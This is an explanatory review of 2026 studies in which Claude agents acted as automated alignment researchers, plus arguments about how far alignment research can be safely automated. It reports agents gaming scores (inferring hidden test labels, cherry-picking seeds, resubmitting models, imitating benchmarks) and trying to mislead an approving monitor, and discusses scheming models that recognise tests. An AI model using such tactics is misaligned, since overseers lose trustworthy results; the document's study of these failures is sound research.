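In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which Claude agents worked as automated alignment researchers. In both, people chose the problem and built the tests, and the agents received a score for each attempt. The agents tried far more methods than anyone could rerun by hand, so how much to trust the results depends on how they were checked.

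### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only the answers of a less capable one. The weak teacher stands for people, and the strong student for a future AI system that can do things they cannot. A student that only imitates its teacher will copy the teacher's mistakes, so researchers want to train the student to use abilities the teacher lacks.

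They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "achieved" is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the student's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75. A student as accurate as its teacher scores 0, and a less accurate one gets a negative score.

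In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The main task was to decide which of two chatbot responses people had preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace, shared findings and code with the others, and could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, their best method had a PGR of 0.97.

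In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. In a second run without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human PGR. Prescribing a fixed workflow also slowed them down.

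People could understand the methods. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, based on the teacher's confidence and which response the untrained student prefers. It corrects the labels, trains the student on them, and uses the improved student to correct them again. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the way the student's network groups similar texts. Wen and colleagues write that they could understand and check such ideas in far less time than they would have needed to invent them.

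The comparison with people gave the agents an advantage. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, while the agents put in 800. The people also tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could request unlimited scores from the server, so 0.97 is not a true held-out score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods.

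### Shortcuts

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, some by using patterns in the data. In a maths task, the student had to judge whether a solution was right. The most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher. In a coding task, an agent grouped the solutions by which language model had probably written them, because some models were right more often than others.

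Other shortcuts exploited the scoring. Agents trained models using the same method with many random seeds, kept the one with the luckiest result and used it to train the next. They also worked out some hidden test labels from the scores the server returned. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the teacher and the student unnecessary.

None of the researchers had predicted any of these shortcuts, and when they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts, but the number it detected does not show how many it missed.

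Researchers often look for shortcuts with an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ in some way from the training data. The test can expose a shortcut only if the new data lack the pattern the shortcut relies on. In the maths and coding tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the out-of-distribution questions. The out-of-distribution coding problems were harder ones from the same collection, so the same pattern probably held there too.

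### Tests on other data and a production model

Because the maths and coding tasks were so easy to cheat on, Wen and colleagues ran the main search on the chat data and kept the other two tasks for testing the methods it produced. They tested two of the best methods, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which is still twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on code. This second method relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

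These results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had developed both methods on chat data. They show that success on one dataset can carry over to very different ones, but two methods are too few to tell how often it does.

A trial on a production model was less successful. Wen and colleagues adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, and it improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the description. According to the technical report, however, the trial used the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78, rather than the method that scored 0.97.

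The method relies on which response the untrained student prefers, and on the production data these preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely by making the model answer A or B immediately, but they did not try letting it reason first. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method fails on large models or they adapted it badly.

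The April study shows that agents can make rapid progress on a problem with a clear score and cheap experiments, and that at least one of their methods works on other kinds of data. There is still no evidence that any of these methods improves a production model.

### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave the agents a broader job. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to train small models to stop misbehaving in ten ways. The study first appeared in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the revised version makes more cautious claims.

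For each failure, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Saying under pressure what it knows to be false | 82% |
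| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
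| Hallucination | Making claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These percentages are geometric means across the benchmarks. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)<sup>1/3</sup>, or 40%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so agents cannot score well by concentrating on the easiest one.

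The models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the model with the most room for improvement, so the gains would probably be smaller on models that already behave well.

### Safeguards against the earlier shortcuts

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Every attempt followed the same steps:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then chooses a method.
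2. It describes the method in a short paper. The system freezes this text before any results exist, so the agent cannot change its explanation to fit them.
3. One monitor reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model. Another rejects the method if the code does not match the description.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
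5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

The scoring program accepts only code that the monitors have approved. It also keeps the test questions, including those of a held-out benchmark for each failure, in an account the agents cannot read. In April the agents had submitted individual predictions, which helped them work out hidden labels. This time they submitted a whole model and received only overall scores for each benchmark.

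An agent that receives a score after every attempt can overfit a benchmark even if it never sees the questions, as the experiments on held-out data described earlier show. Chen and colleagues argue that such overfitting is impossible when the questions are hidden, but they also note that choosing the best of roughly 150 scored methods inflates the result.

The benchmarks are also mostly public, so Claude may have seen some of them during its original training. The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks and could search the web. In one transcript, an agent planned to make its training data look different from the instruction categories in IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, so it evidently knew the categories.

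### Did the improvements carry over?

For each of the ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the training had made no difference, this result would occur by chance in about one in 1,000 studies. This is good evidence that the methods help beyond the benchmarks they were scored on, although beating an untrained model is a low bar. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out data came from a separate part of a benchmark the agents were already optimising, so those two tests were easier to pass.

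An additional experiment shows that a single held-out benchmark can be misleading. Chen and colleagues had agents optimise just one prompt-injection benchmark, then tested the winning method on three others:

| Benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (optimised) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent (the held-out benchmark) | 69.4% |

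The method had learned almost nothing that helped on Tensor Trust, yet it did very well on InjecAgent, the benchmark that the main study used as its held-out test for this failure. Anyone who checked only InjecAgent would have concluded that the method worked generally.

In a larger version of the experiment, on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised a different benchmark. Every team improved its own benchmark, but on average the winning methods made almost no difference on benchmarks they had not been optimised for. Some methods raised their scores mainly by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Optimising several benchmarks together, as in the main study, makes such narrow solutions less likely.

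Chen and colleagues also tested the trained models with Petri, the auditing program described in the previous section. This is the study's cleanest test because the agents in the main study never saw Petri's scores and nobody used those scores to choose a method. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The improvements remained when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

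The improvement was much larger for prompt injection than for deception. Petri's scores run from 1 (safest) to 10. For prompt injection, the best method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, closing about 86% of the gap to a perfect score, slightly more than on the benchmarks. For deception, it lowered the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, closing about 28% of the gap, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. Benchmark scores can therefore greatly overstate how much a model's behaviour has improved in open-ended conversation.

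Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods for these two failures. Mid-ranked methods scored 5.4 on deception and 2.5 on prompt injection, about as well as the winners. Most of the search beyond these methods may therefore have improved the benchmark scores without making the models safer. But they audited only four methods per failure, and they point out that small models trained for 30 minutes may have had little room left to improve.

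### The capability check

Safety training can make a model less useful, so the scoring program also tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap is a weak test. If a model follows 70% of 200 instructions before training, its score has a margin of error of about 6 points. The trained model's margin is similar, so the intervals stop overlapping only when its score has dropped by about 13 points. A standard test of the difference between the two scores would detect a drop of 9 or 10 points. Because both models get the same instructions, comparing their results on each one could detect even smaller drops.

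According to Chen and colleagues, the check misses drops in score smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction following, measured by IFEval, dropped in all ten cases. For five failures (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination), it dropped by 9.5 to 12 points. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Each of these drops was small enough to pass the check, but a drop in instruction following in all ten cases is very unlikely to be due to chance.

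Anthropic nevertheless announced in August that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The first version of the paper also claimed to preserve general capability, while the revised version says "largely preserving". The appendix of both versions says that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not certify that capability is unchanged. Results on general knowledge were better, with no loss after the fixes for eight of the ten failures.

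### The comparison with human researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper about at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write down an idea, which the study's organisers then implemented. On all seven failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that idea.

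The people who proposed ideas could not test them. An agent could see that one benchmark had not improved and fix the problem on its next attempt, while a person whose idea had the same fault scored zero, because the geometric mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows that about 150 attempts with feedback beat a few without it, which would probably also be true if people had made all the attempts.

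Anthropic's announcement includes a chart in which the agents close 85% of the gap on deception and people close 20%. The agents' figure is the average of the best results from several long searches, while the human figure is the average of six single ideas. When Anthropic compares the agents' best method with the best human idea, the agents' advantage is only 20%. The two were also similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

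The agents had a clearer advantage in cost. Running Claude cost about $4 an hour per agent, not counting the processors for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from the human ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups reached similar scores. Agents in both groups could read the same published research, so the comparison shows only that a person's suggestion added little to what the agents could find there.

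The agents relied heavily on that literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier work. For power seeking, 95% taught the model to prefer one response over another. The study's 1,601 methods are therefore mostly variations on a few known ideas.

### Looking for cheating

After the searches finished, Claude Sonnet 5 read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and flagged suspicious ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged attempts in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, it tried to mislead the monitor that approves methods. Some attempts involved more than one of these.

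Only one of the 39 cheating attempts reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and it did so by repeating a method that already worked well. None of the 39 became a reported result, so the known cheating did not affect the study's conclusions.

Undetected cheating is harder to rule out. Opus 4.8 checked only cases that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not find cheating that Sonnet 5 had missed. Chen and colleagues don't report a miss rate for their monitors. Planting known cheating attempts among the records would let them measure it, as Zhou did with faulty astronomy tools. People could also read a random sample of the 1,562 unflagged records. If they read 200 and found no cheating, up to about 1.5% of the unflagged records, or 23, could still contain it.

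The monitors that approved the methods ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they may overlook the agents' mistakes. The earlier results on shared errors suggest that a monitor from another company would help only partly. Nobody has measured how large the problem is here.

Much of the evidence of cheating came from the agents' reasoning, where they often described their plans. For this reason, Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most cases, but it warns that future models may not reveal their intentions so openly.

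### Larger models and an early version of Claude

Chen and colleagues also had agents reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Here the agents optimised Petri's scores directly. A model can easily look safer by refusing to help, so Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original.

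On GLM-4-32B, the best version that passed this check scored 21.6 out of 100, while the best rejected version scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed because they refused too much. Without the check, the agents would have reported more than twice the improvement, much of it gained by making the model less helpful.

The winning versions also barely passed the check. On GLM-4-32B, the winner's confidence interval just touched the highest value allowed, and on Qwen2.5-72B, the winner passed by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10. When agents test many versions against a noisy check, the winner is likely to have been lucky on the check as well as on the score. Measuring refusals again on new conversations would show whether these versions really pass.

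In the most ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, so the trial resembles a future in which AI systems help to align their successors. Sonnet 5 could choose only the training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and training on the best one, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

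Petri was an independent test in the main study, but in this trial it was both the score that the agent was trying to raise and the only measure of success that Chen and colleagues report. Sonnet 5 had more than 50 attempts at improving this score, so its best result includes some luck and possibly some fitting to Petri's style of conversation. The trial shows that a small amount of well-chosen data can greatly improve a strong model's Petri score. To find out whether the model became almost as safe as the released one, researchers would have to test both on a measure that the agent had not optimised.

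Anthropic calculates that the winning data were about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training. But the trial measured only ten failures, and Chen and colleagues say the result does not directly apply to alignment as a whole. They also did not test whether the improvements would last through the further training on other tasks that a production model would normally receive.

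No outside group seems to have published a replication of either study. Anthropic has released the code for both, so other researchers could rerun the searches with a different company's model as the agent and the monitor. They could also test the winning methods on benchmarks written after Anthropic trained Opus 4.8, since the agents could not have known those benchmarks.

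## Which alignment questions do these checks not reach?

In both of Anthropic's studies, people chose what to measure and agents tried to improve it. A developer deciding whether to deploy a powerful new model needs a broader, overall safety assessment, which combines many studies into an estimate of how likely the model is to be unsafe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that research by AI agents could lead to an assessment that is convincing but badly wrong.

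Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of agents studies how to align the next. The developer deploys a new generation if its assessment is good enough, and that generation then joins the research on its successor. Their main concern is scheming, in which an AI system strategically pursues a hidden goal. If one assessment missed a scheming agent, that agent would help assess its successors, so the mistake could affect all later assessments.

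The argument assumes that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it. It also leaves out the case where nobody finds a way to align the next model, since researchers would then at least know they had failed.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers can measure alignment only through proxies. They can't give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. Instead they test its honesty, examine its internal activity, or experiment on weaker models.
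2. Judging what the proxies show is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A fuzzy task has no clear criterion of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. On hard-to-supervise ones, human judgement is systematically flawed, so people's approval does not show that an answer is right.
3. The errors that survive review are the ones reviewers miss. Agents learn partly from human approval, so their training removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest.
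4. Learning from failure is not safe. Physicists can correct a wrong theory after an experiment contradicts it. In alignment, the failure that reveals the mistake could be a misaligned system already in use.

Proxies can also give conflicting results. In the August study, the best fix for deception helped much less in conversations with Petri than on the benchmarks. Petri is a proxy too, so neither result shows how often the model would deceive real users.

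Training an agent on reviewers' approval can make their review less effective. Suppose an agent's work contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or about 52 in total. If training then removes those same shares of each kind, the agent's next work will contain about 2 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones, and the same reviewers will catch only about 7 of these 47. The number of errors will have fallen by about half, but the number caught will have fallen by almost 90%, so the work will look much better than it is.

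Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why agents' errors may be harder to find than people's. Agents can make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could realize from the name that it is being tested. Agents also produce more work than people can review carefully, and they may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

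Many current errors are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. They explain how a wrong assessment could survive review but don't estimate how often that would happen. Their main example of flawed judgement is the belief of 19th-century physicists that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, a belief that experiments eventually corrected. Developers can likewise learn from the failures of today's models when the harm is limited. The fourth premise matters most for a future model whose first serious failure nobody could undo.

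### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Even if every study is sound, combining them can give a wrong answer. Suppose ten studies each favour "safe" by 2 to 1, meaning that a safe model is twice as likely as an unsafe one to produce the result. If the studies are independent, the factors multiply to 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 0.1%.

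But suppose all ten studies assume that the model cannot tell when it is being tested, and there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, an unsafe model behaves well in the tests and produces the same results as a safe one. An unsafe model is then

0.9 × (1/1,024) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

times as likely as a safe model to produce all ten results. The studies together favour "safe" by only 1/0.101, or about 10 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is about 9%, roughly 90 times the first estimate.

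| Studies, each favouring "safe" by 2 to 1 | Combined factor if independent | With a 1% chance that a shared assumption is false | With a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100 | 10.0 |

More studies that rely on the same assumption hardly help, because the combined factor can never exceed 1 divided by the chance that the assumption is false. An eleventh study that did not need the assumption would double the factor to about 20. Testing the assumption would help more. If the test lowered the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the original ten studies would favour "safe" by 91 to 1.

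When a test can fail in a hidden way, additional positive results can even make a conclusion less likely. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a Roman pot that is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element is positive 70% of the time for British clay and 30% of the time for Italian clay. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive results, then falls to about 62% after 20. An ordinary British pot would probably have tested negative at least once by then, so 20 positive results in a row suggest that the maker added the element.

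If a faulty LLM judge would pass everything, a very long run of perfect scores is a reason to check the judge, for example by giving it transcripts with planted faults.

Researchers can allow for a shared assumption only if they know about it. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them do, so comparing studies in pairs may not reveal the problem. The dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it could not may fail at once.

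Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, sometimes draw a network linking each piece of evidence to the assumptions behind it. The network shows the known dependencies, but someone still has to estimate how likely each assumption is to be false, and estimates like the 10% in the example are hard to check. Asking an agent to pick a few key studies would simplify the network, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice.

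### Starting with research that experiments can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He groups research by how people can evaluate it. Some projects have a number to improve, such as a benchmark score. In most empirical science, success is less clear-cut, but experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people can only think and argue before they have to decide, and their record is much weaker.

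Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research resembles empirical science. Researchers who plant a fault in a model can check whether an audit finds it. They have some advantages over biologists, since they can examine a model's internal activity directly and repeat experiments at the speed of a computer. He would therefore automate this kind of research first and use it to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. For example, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark. The results would help them judge how far to trust the model on problems they cannot mark.

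Carlsmith's immediate goal is agents that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and whose research should be easier to evaluate than superhuman work. He accepts that a safety case for such agents is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. But he is cautiously optimistic that people could do the conceptual part without much help from AI.

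Bowkis and colleagues see more judgement in ordinary experiments. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide what to look for, what situation to create and how to interpret the response. The earlier results on forks support this view, since different analysts made different defensible choices with the same data. Carlsmith's order of work still makes sense, because it is better to start with mistakes that an experiment can expose. The disagreement is about the last step, from problems people can mark to problems they cannot. Success on the first kind is evidence about the second, but deciding how strong that evidence is takes the same kind of judgement as assessing any other proxy.

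### Tests need a safety case too

Some plans would let agents invent new training methods and have people judge the methods only by how the trained models perform in tests. *Automation collapse*, an essay on such plans, argues that people would still have to show that a method is safe. They would need grounds for believing that the tests would catch an unsafe model if the agents produced one. That requires a safety case for the whole set-up, including the agents, their tools and the tests, as thorough as the case for a method that people had written themselves. In this sense the automated plan "collapses" into a human-designed one, though it may still be much faster.

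A safety case is harder to write for some tasks than for others. For a formal proof, it can be short because a proof checker verifies every step. For a training method meant to prevent scheming, it has to explain why a scheming model would fail the tests. The essay suggests asking whether a simpler set-up would work as well. For instance, people could train one model solely to find situations in which another misbehaves, instead of letting an agent design experiments without restriction. It is easier to analyse what the simpler system could miss.

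People can instead read the agents' methods and check the reasoning behind them. Wen and colleagues could do this with the methods from the April study. But they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest also training agents to make their work understandable.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that fixing known failures is comparatively safe to automate, because success is measured on a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. This is a good reply about scoring, but people still have to decide whether the benchmark represents the failure they care about. Chen and colleagues also accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to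 supervise.

Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark for agents to use, and that others may appear only after a model has worked for days, so testing for them is slow. They suggest training a model on the history of earlier AI systems to predict which failures the next system will have. Anthropic gives political bias as an example of a failure that the August study did not measure. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents eventually design the benchmarks too, a flaw in one could mislead all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

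### Research finished after the model's training

To test a remedy, researchers need tasks that are hard to supervise but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training cutoff. An agent could receive the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of a project and continue the work. Researchers would then compare its conclusions with the original team's. This extends the known-answer test and uses held-out data, since the model cannot have read the result.

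Carlsmith proposes a version that tests the supervisors too. Physicists who know little about string theory would use an AI system to help them try to reproduce recent results in that field. Success would be evidence that people can supervise research they could not evaluate alone.

TheoPhysEval, the set of unpublished physics problems described earlier, shows that researchers can build tests from work a model has not seen. But its problems had definite numerical answers, so it did not test the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Completed projects also give a biased sample of research, because settled questions are probably easier to judge than open ones. And few results have appeared since a new model was trained, so researchers have little to test it on. They can use more results if they test older models, but those may behave differently from the ones they want to assess.

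### Experts, novices and debate

Researchers can have novices supervise an AI system on a task that is hard for novices to judge but easy for experts, then ask experts whether the novices reached the right answer. The novices stand in for people supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. This extends the sampling audit, which checked a machine's labels against human labels, by checking the novices' answers against experts' labels.

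Carlsmith points to two early experiments on ways of helping people supervise AI. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could consult an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than the chatbot alone or people without it. Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time when two people who had read the story each argued for a different answer, and 74% of the time when only one person argued, for an answer that was wrong half the time.

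The second experiment tested debate between humans, a method researchers hope to use with AI debaters instead. Debate extends independent checking by giving the second checker a reason to look for faults in the first one's work. It can also break a large question into smaller ones. If one debater attacks a single step of a long argument, the judge may need to examine only that step.

Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with using debate for an overall safety assessment. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard to judge, such as how much we can infer about a strong model from an experiment on a weak one. The answers are also probabilities that may depend on one another, while existing forms of debate mostly treat an argument like a proof, in which one false step refutes the conclusion. In the example of the ten studies, a judge could examine each study separately, correctly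 accept that it favours "safe" by 2 to 1, and still arrive at 1,024 to 1. A good debater would point out the shared assumption, but the judge would then have to estimate how likely it was to be false.

*Automation collapse* lists two other known problems. A model may recognise that an argument is wrong without being able to show a person where the mistake is. People may also make the same mistake no matter how they are asked the question, and agents could exploit this. The experiment with stories does not settle whether debate can overcome these problems, because each question had one correct answer that the debaters could find in the text.

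Researchers could test the combining step directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents forecast sets of events that influence one another, then checking the forecasts against what happened. They also propose that agents replace a large body of research with a few new studies that reflect its findings. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and its accuracy would show how much the new studies had preserved. People could check a few studies more carefully than thousands. But if the original research shared a false assumption, a faithful replacement would probably contain it too, so accurate predictions would not show that the original conclusions were true.

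### Planted errors in papers

Bowkis and colleagues also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of alignment papers and another team tries to find them with the help of other agents. This extends the tests in which researchers planted defects in astronomy tools and hidden behaviours in models. The contest would show which kinds of error get past which kinds of review.

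Researchers have already run simpler tests on single papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 papers, all posted after the tested models' training cutoffs. The errors included wrong signs in equations, inconsistent numbers and misreported citations. The best of the 12 systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10% on unaltered copies. The choice of model mattered most. Three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points.

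Some errors were hard to find without evidence from outside the paper. In astrophysics papers, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built to retrieve and read the cited papers found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no advantage on machine learning papers, where the models' training seemed to have covered the literature already.

Human reviewers also miss many planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review, describes an experiment with more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. They read papers containing nine major planted errors and found between 2.6 and 3.0 of them on average. These errors differed from those in the tests of AI systems, so the detection rates are not directly comparable.

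How many planted errors reviewers find depends heavily on who plants them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, first planted errors in psychology papers, but they turned out to be too easy for AI models. He then made harder ones, partly by deleting important information. Of the 100 errors in the final set, the best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. Combining the systems' comments would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The best system alone made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked whether those that matched no planted error were right.

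All seven errors that no system found were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's preregistration details and its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, readers could not rule out that the researchers had reported only favourable results.

A shared false assumption may be just as hard to notice, because none of the papers mentions it and everything they do say can be correct. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only errors that a reviewer could locate in a paper and check objectively, so their detection rates do not apply to unstated assumptions. For a closer test, researchers could write several sets of papers. The papers in each set would be sound on their own terms but all rely on the same unstated assumption, which would be false in half of the sets. Researchers could then measure how often reviewers identify the assumption,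 and whether the reviewers' overall safety assessments are less confident when it is false.
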